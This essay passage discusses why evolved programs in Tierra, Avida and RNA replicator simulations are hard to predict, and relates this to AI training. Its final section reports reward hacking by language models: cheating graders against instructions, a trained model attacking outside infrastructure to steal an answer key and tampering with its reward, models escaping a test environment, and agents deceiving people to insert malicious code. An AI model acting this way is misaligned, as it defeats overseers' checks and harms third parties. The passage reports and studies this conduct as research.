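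Ray's hosts and parasites provide a more useful coarse description. The equations for their cycles refer only to the two population sizes, not to what any instruction does. Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that features should count as weakly emergent only if they are compressible, meaning that a short description can capture them. A forecast is a short description, so a forecaster can hope to state only compressible features.

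Bedau describes a successful forecast of this kind. In a model by Norman Packard, agents search a grid for resources, and their genes determine how they respond to what they sense nearby. Runs with fixed mutation rates had shown that populations did best just below a threshold between roughly one mutation in a thousand and one in a hundred. At lower rates the population produced too few new strategies, and at higher rates it lost good ones. Bedau and Seymour reasoned that if each agent's mutation rate could itself evolve, selection should bring the rates down to this range. The rates fell as predicted, while rates that had no effect on survival drifted randomly. They then scrambled every agent's behavioural genes at step 333,333, so that new strategies mattered more than old ones. The mutation rate rose, as their hypothesis implied, and fell again once the population had recovered. Nobody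 could have listed the births and deaths in these runs without simulating them. Bedau and Seymour based their forecast on earlier runs and an argument about what selection would favour, rather than deriving it from the code.

### How many programs there are to check

A programmer who cannot deduce the strategies from the rules also cannot find them by testing every possible genome, because there are too many. Tierra has 32 instructions and its ancestor is 80 instructions long, so there are 32⁸⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible genomes of that length. A computer that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. Ray wrote that the number of these genomes that can reproduce was unknown. In several days of running, his system collected more than 29,000 self-replicating genomes of over 300 lengths, a negligible fraction of the possible genomes.

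Evolution in Tierra began with one program and altered it a little at a time, rather than sampling the 10¹²⁰ possible genomes at random. The ancestor had 80 instructions of five bits each, so only 400 mutants differ from it by a single bit, and one of these produced the first parasite.

Ray could have tested all 400 mutants by putting each one in an empty memory next to an ancestor and running the pair for 20,000 steps in total. An ancestor needs 813 steps per copy, so this allows about two dozen births, enough for the mutant's short offspring to reproduce. If Ray had then run each new genome alone, he would have seen that the parasite multiplies beside an ancestor but not by itself. The paired tests would have taken 8 million steps, or about 40 minutes on his laptop, which executed about 12 million steps an hour.

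| Bits changed | Mutants of the ancestor | Time for the paired tests on Ray's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 40 minutes |
| 2 | 79,800 | 5.5 days |
| 3 | 10.6 million | 2 years |
| 4 | 1.05 billion | 200 years |

The same figures let us estimate when the parasite should appear. Copying flips one bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and a flip in a copy of the ancestor hits the critical bit one time in 400. One copy in every 5,000 to 12,500 is therefore such a mutant, which works out to one every 4 to 10 million steps. Background mutation also flips one of the memory's 300,000 bits every 10,000 steps. When the memory is full of ancestors, about 375 of those bits are critical, one in each ancestor, which adds another mutant every 8 million steps. Together, the two sources produce the mutant about once every 2.7 to 4.5 million steps. This estimate is rough because some mutants die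 early and parasites can also arise in other ways, but it agrees with Ray's report that parasites typically began to emerge within the first few million steps.

The first parasite was therefore a surprise because nobody had looked. Ray had no reason to look, but neither irreducibility nor the vast number of genomes would have prevented him. He could have discovered in an afternoon what kind of strategy would appear, how it would work and roughly when, but not the exact step or the organism in which it would first occur.

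The one-bit check cannot be extended to everything that evolved later, because each additional flipped bit multiplies the work by roughly a hundred. A faster computer would allow only a few more flips. The hyper-parasite that Ray analysed differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions, and about 10⁴⁶ possible genomes differ from it by that many. That number exaggerates the difficulty, because only some of the 19 differences help the hyper-parasite take over a parasite's processor, and the rest may be incidental. A forecaster could also repeat the one-bit check on whichever organisms were common at the time, which would mean testing only 395 mutants for an organism of 79 instructions. But each mutant would have to run among the organisms then alive, and the results would go out of date as the population changed.

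### Success that changes what succeeds next

A small model shows how quickly such answers go out of date. Suppose a memory holds three types of program. Plain copiers reproduce quickly but parasites can use their code. Resistant copiers are slower but safe. Unlike those in Tierra, the parasites in this model also slow their hosts down. In each round, the average program makes this many copies:

- plain copier: 10 − 8 × (the parasites' share of the population)
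- parasite: 16 × (the plain copiers' share)
- resistant copier: 8

Random deaths then return the population to its original size. Starting with 80% plain copiers and 10% of each other type, the shares change as follows, with the number of copies per program in brackets:

| Round | Plain copiers | Parasites | Resistant copiers | Fastest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% (9.2) | 10% (12.8) | 10% (8) | Parasite |
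| 7 | 46% (6.2) | 48% (7.4) | 6% (8) | Resistant |
| 17 | 42% (8.6) | 18% (6.8) | 40% (8) | Plain |
| 25 | 62% (8.9) | 14% (9.9) | 24% (8) | Parasite |

The best type changes over time even though the three formulas stay the same. Parasites spread while plain copiers are common, and this uses up their hosts. Resistant copiers then gain and the parasites decline, which makes the resistant copiers' slower speed a handicap again.

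Whether a new mutant's lineage survives in a population like this can depend on when the mutant arises. At round 0, the average program makes 9.4 copies, so the resistant copiers' share falls by 15% in one round. At round 7, the average is 6.8 and their share grows by 17%. The lineage of a single resistant mutant would probably die out if it began at round 0, but might take over if it began at round 7. Because mutations occur at random, even a forecaster who understood resistance perfectly could not say which mutant would succeed.

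Wolfram evolved a strategy with four internal states to play matching pennies, a game that one player wins when the two choices match and the other wins when they differ. He mutated the strategy repeatedly and kept each change that did not reduce its average payoff. Against a fixed opponent, the payoff rose in jumps until the strategy won every round in the long run. When he let the opponent evolve by the same procedure, the lead passed back and forth. The game and the method of mutation were the same in both cases, so the instability came from the evolving opponent.

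A strategy's rank also depends on which others are present. Tit for tat won Robert Axelrod's tournaments, where people had submitted the entries. Among Wolfram's 22 two-state strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat ranked far down the list. The strategy with the highest average was "grim trigger", which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for ever. The rankings also changed as more rounds were played. Grim trigger took the lead only after 13 rounds, and the final order among the 956 three-state strategies took more than 500 rounds to emerge.

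Ray described his organisms as inventing their own fitness functions. At first, an organism in Tierra succeeded by copying itself efficiently and avoiding errors. After parasites appeared, its success also depended on whether a neighbour could use its code. Similar changes undid the hyper-parasites' defence, which Ray had thought ironclad.

Moving targets do not by themselves make a system unpredictable. Anyone can calculate every round of the three-type model, because the list of types is complete. Prediction becomes difficult when mutation keeps adding new types. Moving targets also cannot explain the surprises in most engineering experiments, where the scoring rule stayed the same from one generation to the next. Peter Krčah's tall creatures scored well under a fixed rule that he had misjudged, and they did not have to respond to any rival's new strategy.

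### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Lehman and colleagues compare such results to stories in which a genie grants a wish exactly as worded. The experimenter wants something that the score does not measure, and usually does not notice the difference because every solution that comes to mind satisfies both. Krčah assumed that the block that started lowest would still be near the bottom when a creature jumped. He could easily have calculated the score of a creature that turned upside down, but he had no reason to until he had imagined one.

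Tierra had no score, but Ray's program relied on conventions that the system did not enforce. Programmers expect a program to call its own routines, but Tierra did not require this, and parasites depended on calling the routines of other programs. Programmers also expect a routine to return control to its caller, and hyper-parasites depended on breaking that convention. Tierra also did not require a program to mark its end with a label. In Ray's analysis, another label took on a new meaning in the organisms that had lost their end label, although the rules of the language had not changed.

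Ray could have avoided these assumptions by checking what the system enforced instead of what his own program did. Avida's designers did this in two cases, when they delayed rewards until an organism had divided and when they stopped organisms from reading one another's code. But nobody can tell when a list of assumptions is complete, because a possibility such as a call reaching a neighbour's routine can be listed only after someone has thought of it.

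Exhaustive testing partly solves this, because flipping every bit in turn doesn't require guessing which bits are interesting. But an assumption can still enter through the definition of success. The natural way to find out whether a program works is to run it alone, and that test would have classified the parasite's parent as broken.

Unlike the others, this explanation can be made to fit any failed forecast, because someone can always name an assumption that the forecaster must have made. It tells us something only where there is evidence of what the forecaster believed beforehand, such as Krčah's first repair or Ray's overestimate of the length of the shortest program that can copy itself.

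### Which forecasts each explanation limits

The exact course of a run is the hardest thing to predict. It depends on random mutations, and often on whether a mutant arises while the population is vulnerable to it. In a system without shortcuts, even someone who knew every mutation in advance would have to run the whole history to learn the result. Researchers can still estimate some average waiting times, such as the wait for the first parasite.

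Predictions of how an evolved program will work fail for different reasons depending on how many mutations separate it from a known program. A programmer can test every variant one or two mutations away, so a surprise there usually means that nobody ran the test or that the tester assumed too much about what a working program looks like. Further away, there are too many genomes to test, and the conditions that determine which of them would succeed have not arisen yet. Forecasters then have to rely on imagination, and their unstated assumptions cause the most errors at this distance.

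None of these explanations rules out predicting what kinds of strategy will evolve. Undecidability excludes only a method that works for every program over unlimited time. Irreducible detail can coexist with simple regularities at a larger scale, and someone can predict that some program will exploit its neighbours without listing the genomes involved. When experts fail to predict a kind of strategy, the most likely cause is that they made an assumption that excluded a whole class of strategies, such as that a program unable to copy itself cannot multiply.

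## What repeated runs show to be predictable

Researchers can find out how predictable an evolved strategy is by running the same experiment many times and counting how often the strategy appears. Anecdotes about exploits can't be counted this way because nobody knows how many experiments lie behind them. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the idea of repeating evolution famous in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, which asked whether similar living things would evolve if someone could rewind "life's tape" to the distant past and play it again. He expected very different ones and thought the experiment impossible. With digital organisms, researchers can easily do it on a small scale by starting every run from the same ancestor under the same rules and changing only the seed of the random number generator.

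### Adaptation, chance and history

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) distinguishes two experimental designs. In a parallel replay, identical populations evolve under the same conditions. In a historical difference experiment, populations first evolve separately and then move to new conditions, to test whether their different pasts still affect their evolution. Michael Travisano and colleagues used the historical design on the bacterium *E. coli*. They let 12 populations evolve on one sugar for 2,000 generations, then used three clones from each to start 36 new populations, which evolved on another sugar for 1,000 generations. They estimated how much adaptation, chance and history had each contributed to the results.

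A small example shows how the division works. Suppose an experimenter starts three populations from each of two evolved founders:

| Founder | Founder's score in the new environment | Final scores of its three populations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 19, 20, 21 | 20 |
| B | 14 | 21, 22, 23 | 22 |

The average score rises from 12 to 21, and this gain of 9 is due to adaptation. Populations with the same founder start out identical but end up about a point apart because of chance. The descendants of the two founders average 20 and 22, and this difference is due to history. The founders were four points apart, so half of their difference has disappeared.

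A forecaster who knows about the founders can account for the effects of history but not those of chance, because no one can tell from founder A which of its three populations will do best.

Wagenaar and Adami (2004) applied this analysis to Avida in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*. They moved evolved clones to new environments and found that adaptation mattered most, and history least, when the new environment was unlike the old one. When the environments were more similar, adaptation was slower and history mattered more.

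Travisano's bacteria had lost most of their inherited differences in fitness by the end of the experiment. His team speculated that a much longer history might leave differences too deep for even intense selection to obscure. Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, tested this by varying the length of the history. Ten Avida populations, all descended from one program that could only copy itself, evolved for 500,000 updates (Avida's unit of time), or about 66,000 generations, in an environment that rewarded 38 logic functions. The researchers took the most common genotype from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates, and used each of these 30 founders to start ten populations in each of two new environments. One environment rewarded the 38 old functions and 38 new ones, and the other rewarded only the new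 ones. The resulting 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 updates.

Where the old functions still earned rewards, the speculation was right. Adaptation contributed several times as much to fitness as history did after the shortest history, but history contributed at least as much as adaptation after the longest. Where only new functions earned rewards, adaptation contributed more than even the longest history within a few thousand updates. This contrast appeared in all ten original lineages, which chance alone would produce about once in 500 experiments. It also agrees with Wagenaar and Adami's result. Lineages that had become better or worse at the old functions kept that advantage or disadvantage for as long as those functions earned rewards. When the rewards for them ended, fitness collapsed and most lineages had to start again.

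Selection hardly acted on genome length, which changed less predictably than fitness. Seven of the ten original populations ended with slightly longer genomes than their ancestor, and three ended with shorter ones. In the 600 later populations, final length depended mainly on the founder and on chance. Someone who knew only the list of rewards could have predicted that fitness would rise, but could have predicted almost nothing about genome length.

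### How often a complex function evolves

The best-known replay experiment in Avida concerned EQU, the hardest of the nine logic functions in the standard environment. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 at each position where they match. It takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest EQU program the experimenters could write had 19 instructions. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started 50 populations, each with 3,600 identical organisms that could copy themselves but could not perform any logic functions. After about 16,000 generations, 23 populations had evolved EQU.

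The populations that evolved EQU reached it by very different routes. Lenski and colleagues traced each lineage and counted the generations in which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. The first organism to perform EQU appeared after 51 such steps in one population and 721 in another, although 16 mutations would have been enough in principle. The mutation that completed the function was a substitution, an insertion or a deletion, depending on the population. EQU depended on 17 to 43 instructions. The parents of the first organisms to perform it already performed four to eight of the eight simpler functions, but no particular one was essential, since each was missing from at least one parent.

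In one lineage, the mutation at step 110 destroyed the NAND function and more than halved the organism's fitness. Only two organisms ever had this genotype, and an observer would have expected their line to die out. At the next step, a descendant acquired the EQU function. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in that descendant, it lost EQU, which showed that the function depended on the mutation.

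Lenski and colleagues then stopped rewarding one or two of the eight simpler functions. This gave 36 reward schemes (eight that left out one function and 28 that left out two), and they ran ten populations under each. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), with at least one success under every scheme. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these populations produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million when every function was rewarded). They report that they had expected far fewer successes in this case, because selection would no longer preserve the simpler functions from which organisms build EQU. Zero successes in 50 populations is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

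If each population has a 46% chance of evolving EQU, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is 1 − 0.54¹⁰, or 99.8%. Predicting which populations will succeed is much harder. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives every population a 50% chance scores 0.25. One who knows the true rate and says 46% scores 0.248 on average, which is hardly better. When only EQU was rewarded, no population evolved it, so a forecast of 0% for every population would have had a perfect score.

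A population's odds of evolving a behavior can change sharply during a run. Ferguson (2024) found that a single mutation could turn the evolution of learning in digital organisms from a rare possibility into a near certainty. Such "potentiating" mutations existed in every lineage he examined. An observer who knew that one had occurred could make a confident forecast for that population, but would first have to wait for the mutation.

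Even in one environment, evolution can have more than one likely outcome. White and Adami, in *Bifurcation into functional niches in adaptation*, examined 501 replicate populations in which organisms could succeed in two very different ways. They could replicate quickly, or they could become complex, exploit more of the environment, live longer and replicate more slowly. A forecast for such a case should give the probability of each strategy.

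### Adding parasites on purpose

Ray did not expect parasites to evolve in Tierra, but two decades later researchers were adding them to Avida as an experimental treatment. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) tested whether parasites would make their hosts more complex. A host could reproduce by performing any of the nine logic functions, and harder functions earned no extra reward. A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* later used Avida's parasites too, and notes that hosts and parasites there are distinct from the start and neither can evolve into the other. Such experiments can therefore show how parasites affect their hosts, but not whether parasites will arise.

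Every host population began with organisms that performed only NOT, one of the two simplest functions. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations that had parasites and in none of the 50 that did not. Zaman and colleagues measured complexity as the number of NAND operations in a host's hardest function, and ran several controls to find out which feature of the parasites mattered:

| Treatment | Complexity of the hosts |
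|---|---|
| Hosts and parasites evolve together | Highest |
| The same, with all parasites removed halfway through | Intermediate |
| Parasites kept at the mix of genotypes from halfway through an earlier run | Intermediate |
| Parasites that repeat the changes of an earlier run without responding to the hosts | Intermediate |
| One resistant host and one infectious parasite picked in turn, with no populations | No different from hosts without parasites |
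| No parasites | Lowest |

Biologists, including Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, had long proposed that arms races between species produce complexity. They were right about the kind of outcome, but the usual explanation, that each side simply outdoes the other, does not fit Avida, because a hard function does not protect a host from a parasite that performs it too. Hosts and parasites did not keep alternating between two easy functions, because individual parasites evolved to perform four or five functions and so could still infect types of host that had become rare. A host could escape only by performing a function that few parasites had, usually a harder one. Picking one host and one parasite at a time removes the diversity of parasites, so this explanation predicts that it should also remove the effect on complexity, and it did.

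A further mechanism surprised the researchers. They tested every possible single substitution in the genome of the most common host from each run. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in populations that had evolved with parasites as in those that had evolved without them. The potential for such mutations doesn't help the host itself, but its descendants can escape a parasite with a single mutation, so its lineage is more likely to survive.

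Zaman and colleagues also repeated the experiment starting from high complexity instead of low, with hosts and parasites that performed only EQU. The hosts at first escaped by switching to simpler functions, so their complexity fell, but it levelled off at about the value the other populations had risen to. Average complexity was therefore predictable from the presence of parasites, whatever the starting point, but the timing was not. In 12 of the 50 original runs, the parasites died out.

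### When to expect parasites

The theory of replicators, which biologists developed to explain how life could have begun with RNA, covers whether parasites will arise at all. In *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems*, Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2008) simulated strings of 50 RNA bases on a grid. A string that folds into a certain shape is a catalyst and can copy a neighbouring string that it binds to. A parasite is a string that catalysts copy but that cannot copy anything itself.

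Parasites have an advantage because a catalyst cannot serve as a template while it is copying something else. If a catalyst spends half its time copying others, a parasite that binds equally well is available for copying twice as much of the time. Wherever there are catalysts, then, parasites can exploit them, whatever the sequence of either. This argument does not apply to Tierra, where a host keeps copying itself while a parasite uses its code. But in both systems the copying machinery can be used to copy any neighbour that can reach it, which is enough reason to expect that something will evolve to exploit it.

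Takeuchi and Hogeweg's runs show where that expectation fails. With 0.015 errors per base copied, the population contained one type of catalyst and no separate lineage of parasites. Takeuchi and Hogeweg explain that harmful mutations harm a new parasite most, as it is not yet good at getting itself copied. At 0.013 errors per base, a parasite evolved. At 0.008, a second catalyst appeared that avoided the parasite by binding with different bases, and at 0.004 a second parasite evolved that exploited the second catalyst.

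The arrangement of the molecules determined whether the system survived. When Takeuchi and Hogeweg mixed the strings thoroughly, so that any string could meet any other, every population quickly died out. On the grid, catalysts spread into empty squares in waves, and parasites followed them. Parasites could exhaust their hosts in one place while catalysts kept advancing elsewhere. At error rates above 0.0001, no population on the grid went extinct once it had survived the first few thousand steps.

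The researchers repeated the simulations with different founding catalysts. At low mutation rates, the same four types evolved each time, two catalysts and two parasites, but with very different sequences. The parasite's origin could also differ between runs with the same founder. Copying an RNA string produces its complement, so each catalyst has two forms. The first parasite descended from one form in the run with 0.013 errors per base and from the other in the run with 0.008. Someone who had seen one set of runs could have forecast the types in the next set but not their sequences.

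Ecology can also make an otherwise reliable forecast wrong. In Takeuchi and Hogeweg's simulations, the second catalyst tolerated mutations better than the first but was missing at the highest mutation rates, although "survival of the flattest" suggests that the more robust catalyst should win when mutations are frequent. The second catalyst could compete only where parasites weakened the first, and frequent mutations kept parasites from evolving.

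Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) write in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* that people consider parasites inevitable in systems where replicators copy one another. Their replicators are short programs, as in Tierra, but each copies whichever program it binds to instead of itself. In earlier versions without a grid, the replicators quickly went extinct. On a grid, short parasites appeared almost immediately. Twelve of 20 runs died out, and the other eight were still going after two million steps.

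Replicators in all the surviving runs evolved defences that slowed replication. Adding a fixed delay to each copy helps replicators because it reduces parasites' relative speed advantage. Suppose a replicator has 60 instructions, a parasite has 20, and copying takes one step per instruction. The parasite is copied three times as fast. If the replicator first spends 60 steps rewriting its own code without changing it, copying another replicator takes 120 steps and copying the parasite takes 80, so the parasite is copied only 1.5 times as fast. Replicators also evolved to hand control to their partner partway through and to continue only if the partner's code handed it back, which a stripped-down parasite could not do. The runs shared these general defences but implemented them in different code.

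In the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues analysed most closely, parasites became so rare that only about 6% of reactions involved them. Replicators then lost their burdensome defences, and parasites returned. Ray had expected the opposite when his first parasites died out.

### Similar behaviour from different code

Replays can also test whether competition leads separate runs to the same strategy. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for Core War, where each program tries to make the others crash. A language model (GPT-4.1 mini) rewrote the programs, replacing random mutation. Each round evolved a new program to defeat the champions of previous rounds. The researchers repeated the process from 96 different human-written starting programs and tested the champions against 317 human-written opponents.

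Kumar and colleagues define a champion's behaviour as its list of scores against the human-written programs. They summarise its code with an embedding, a list of numbers that a second language model produces from the text. As the rounds went on, the champions defeated or tied with more of the human-written programs. Champions from different runs also became more alike in behaviour, although their code stayed as varied as before.

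Kumar and colleagues call this convergence between runs "largely unexpected". They had partly expected change to slow within each run, because adding one more opponent to a long list barely alters the task. The convergence is weak and visible only in the statistics of many runs, and their fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

Part of the convergence may follow from improvement alone. Two programs that beat nearly everyone have nearly the same list of scores, even if one wins by copying itself and the other by overwriting its opponents. The evidence is therefore stronger for convergence in performance than in strategy. The researchers did find one feature that strong programs share, which is starting many threads at once. An experienced player could have predicted this, because an opponent has to stop every thread to win.

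Kumar and colleagues got a very different result in a separate experiment, where they evolved programs against one fixed, human-written opponent at a time, for 294 opponents. Together, the evolved programs defeated or tied with 96% of the opponents, but a single program managed only 28% on average. In the runs against past champions, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A were 77% rarer when each new program faced as many as ten previous champions instead of only the latest. Earlier work on competitive training had given good reason to expect this reduction.

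The team also tried to predict from a program's code alone what share of the human-written opponents it would defeat or tie with. A simple linear model, trained on the embeddings of evolved programs with known results, explained about 46% of the variation in this share among programs not used in training. Measuring the share directly takes battles of up to 80,000 steps against each of 317 opponents. Irreducibility may still rule out shortcuts to the exact course of a battle, but average success can be forecast without knowing that course. The forecast still relies on training examples, which here came from a large number of completed simulations.

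An old exploit recurred in a minor form when some of the Core War programs that the language model wrote produced extremely large integers, so Kumar and colleagues had to modify the simulator. Nearly thirty years earlier, evolved players of noughts and crosses had crashed their opponents with enormous coordinates.

### Experiments in which little happened

Replay experiments also count the runs in which nothing notable happened. Collections of surprises omit such runs, which is partly why these collections give the impression that evolution can produce anything. More than half of the populations in Lenski's standard environment never evolved EQU. Self-copying never arose in SUBLEQ, reciprocity never arose unaided in the simulated robots, and Tierra's runs eventually produced only neutral variants.

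The range of outcomes can be narrow even when something does evolve. When Zaman's hosts first had to evolve an alternative to NOT, eight other functions were available, but in the vast majority of cases they evolved NAND, the only one as simple as NOT. Hosts without parasites also became slightly more complex over time. They began with one of the simplest functions that allowed them to reproduce, and anything simpler died out, so random change could only raise their average complexity. Gould compared this to a drunkard who staggers out of a pub and ends up at the kerb because the pub wall blocks the other direction.

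Bryson (2012), in *The Evolutionary Potential of Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, altered the instructions available to Avida's organisms and the types of mutation they underwent, and compared the results in seven environments. The populations' final fitness varied little even when these alterations were large, though it did depend on their earlier history and the mutation rate. An experimenter can therefore sometimes forecast how well organisms will do without knowing which instructions they will use. In the soups of Z80 programs, by contrast, the choice of instructions strongly affected how quickly efficient copiers took over.

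### Forecasts made before the runs

If an outcome recurs in a high proportion of runs, someone who had seen earlier runs could have predicted it, but this does not show that anyone would have predicted it from the rules. To show that, someone has to make a forecast before the first run and report it to readers.

A few such forecasts exist besides Bedau and Seymour's on mutation rates and Clune's on green beards. Travisano's speculation about long histories was published decades before Bundy and colleagues tested it, and it held in one of their two environments. Takeuchi and Hogeweg predicted a sequence in which a host acquires a parasite and the parasite makes room for a second host. Fourteen years later, in 2022, *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* reported simulations and experiments with real RNA that supported this prediction.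 Adami used information theory to calculate how likely a random sequence is to copy itself, and *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (2015) describes how he and Thomas LaBar then tested the theory on billions of random Avida programs.

More detailed knowledge can support more detailed forecasts. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, studied traits that depend on overlapping sets of genes, so that selection on one trait can also change another. Knowing in detail which genotypes were fitter helped them predict the outcome. Learning this takes a lot of testing and is easiest for genotypes similar to existing ones.

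Most other stated expectations appear in the same paper as the result. Lenski and colleagues write that they expected EQU to evolve less often without rewards for simpler functions, and Zaman and colleagues say what their explanation implied for each control. There is no reason to doubt these accounts, and the reasoning in them followed from known theory. But a reader cannot tell how confident the researchers were, or how many other expectations failed and were never published.

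A better test would take little extra work. Before a set of 50 runs, the organisers could give several people the rules and the founding program, and show some of them a few trial runs as well. Each person would list the kinds of strategy they expected, how each would work, and when it would first appear, with a probability for every item. Comparing the two groups would show how much of their accuracy comes from knowing the rules and how much from having watched the system. The organisers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a match, because otherwise a forecast of "some kind of parasite" would count as correct for almost any dependence between programs.

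Forecasters can assign a probability to "something that is not on my list", even though they cannot assign one to a specific strategy they have not thought of. If they gave that entry 5% and judges then found unlisted strategies in half of the runs, the difference would measure how much the forecasters had underestimated the chance of a strategy they had not listed.

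## What the record implies for AI systems

Modern AI systems resemble evolved programs in one important respect, which is that nobody writes their behaviour. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of billions of numerical weights that a training procedure sets. Developers first train the model to predict human text. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some researchers therefore treat digital organisms as a warning about AI. Their argument has three steps:

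1. Optimisation rewards what the score measures, whether or not the designer wants it.
2. Optimisation tries behaviour that the designer never considered.
3. Trained systems will therefore find ways of scoring well that their designers missed.

Sims's falling creatures and GenProg's empty lists support both premises in the case of evolution. But language models don't learn by random mutation, and most don't reproduce. They also start with a great deal of knowledge from human text, and their developers already know about reward hacking.

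### Training without mutation

Reinforcement learning estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the average score, then shifts all the weights in the direction that raises it. A simple case shows how close this comes to selection. Suppose a share *p* of attempts use an exploit, which scores *a* points more than an honest attempt. If the attempts were organisms that reproduced according to their scores, *p* would change in each small step by an amount proportional to

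*a p*(1 − *p*)

Now suppose that a single weight θ sets the share, through the standard formula *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>), and that training adjusts θ. The change in *p* is then proportional to

*a p*²(1 − *p*)²

Both expressions are positive if the exploit scores higher and the model sometimes uses it, and both are zero if the model never uses it. When *p* is 1%, training is about a hundred times slower than selection for steps of the same size, but it moves in the same direction. Refinements in practical methods change the speed. The premise that optimisation rewards what the score measures does not depend on mutation or reproduction.

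Developers can look for exploits and withhold the reward. Suppose their checks catch a share *d* of exploiting attempts, a caught attempt scores 0, an uncaught one scores 1, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability *q*. Training still favours the exploit if

1 − *d* > *q*

On a task that the model solves honestly 80% of the time, catching a quarter of the exploits is enough to discourage them. On a task that it solves 5% of the time, the checks must catch more than 95%. If a caught attempt also loses a point, training favours the exploit only when 1 − 2*d* > *q*, where *d* is the fraction of exploits caught and *q* is the honest success rate. Catching 48% is then enough even for the hard task. But no penalty affects an exploit that the checks never catch, and training favours that exploit on any task the model sometimes fails.

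Language models differ most from digital organisms in which strategies they try. Digital organisms can evolve a complicated strategy only if the intermediate steps improve fitness or at least do little harm, which is why reciprocity never evolved unaided in the simulated robots. A language model can attempt a plan of many steps at once, and it has already learned descriptions of graders, loopholes and cheating from human text. Evolution's failures to find complicated strategies are therefore weak evidence that a trained model will miss them.

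The same search can also produce both good solutions and exploits. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an experiment with AI agents, language models that use software tools to work through a task over many steps. The agents beat human researchers by a wide margin on an AI safety problem, closing 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, but they also discovered reward-hacking strategies.

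### Reward hacking in recent models

Direct measurements of AI systems now supplement the analogy with evolution. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compares five models in four scenarios, some of them adapted from tests by the research groups Palisade and METR. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the results, though a version of it was also among the models tested. OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often even when the instructions told it not to. This evidence differs in kind from Sims's and Krčah's, because their evolved creatures had no access to what the experimenter wanted.

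Impossible tasks make hacking easier to identify, because a model can pass their tests only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a compilation that draws on Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had hack rates of 37.5% and 20% in two conditions on impossible coding problems, the lowest among the models compared. These rates are a poor guide to how often the model hacks in ordinary work, because an impossible task sets *q* to zero and so gives cheating its greatest advantage.

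Evolved creatures offered no way to study how reward hacking affects the rest of a model's behaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model comparable to Anthropic's large Opus models in 80 production environments (tasks with their graders) that they knew could be hacked. They consider the resulting model, "Hacker-Opus", a plausible stand-in for what a real training run might produce if Anthropic had made no serious effort to prevent and detect hacking.

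Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training, and its later misconduct went further than anything it had practised there. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it attacked outside infrastructure to steal an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus still appeared well behaved in evaluations that had no clear grader and offered no high reward for misconduct, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or of trying to gain reward beyond the current task.

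The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change. But because the researchers chose environments they knew to be faulty, it does not show how much hacking it would take to produce the same effect in a more careful training run. They conclude only tentatively that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents of 2026.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares training runs and reports that misalignment, meaning conduct contrary to what the developers intend, rose clearly when a model began to hack, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to. The researchers also tried "inoculation prompts", training instructions that present hacking as acceptable. Models that hacked under these instructions scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never hacked. The way instructions describe a task can therefore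 change how training affects a language model's other behaviour. In Avida, an organism's exploit has the same consequences whatever the experimenter calls it.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks people read too much into such behaviour. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he attributes apparent deception in language models largely to their ability to continue a story. They learn from text by people who deceive, so they produce deception where it fits the context, just as they would profess love in a romance. This can explain how a model is able to misbehave, but not why Hacker-Opus behaved differently from its earlier version, which had also learned from human text but attacked nobody. The inoculation result still supports a narrower form of Boudry's view, that associations learned from text help determine how far cheating spreads.

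### Conduct that testers had not intended

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another company's systems. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) calls this the first publicly known case of its kind. The models did it to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model operating under reduced safeguards.

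A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. The test was a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, with internet access deliberately switched on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

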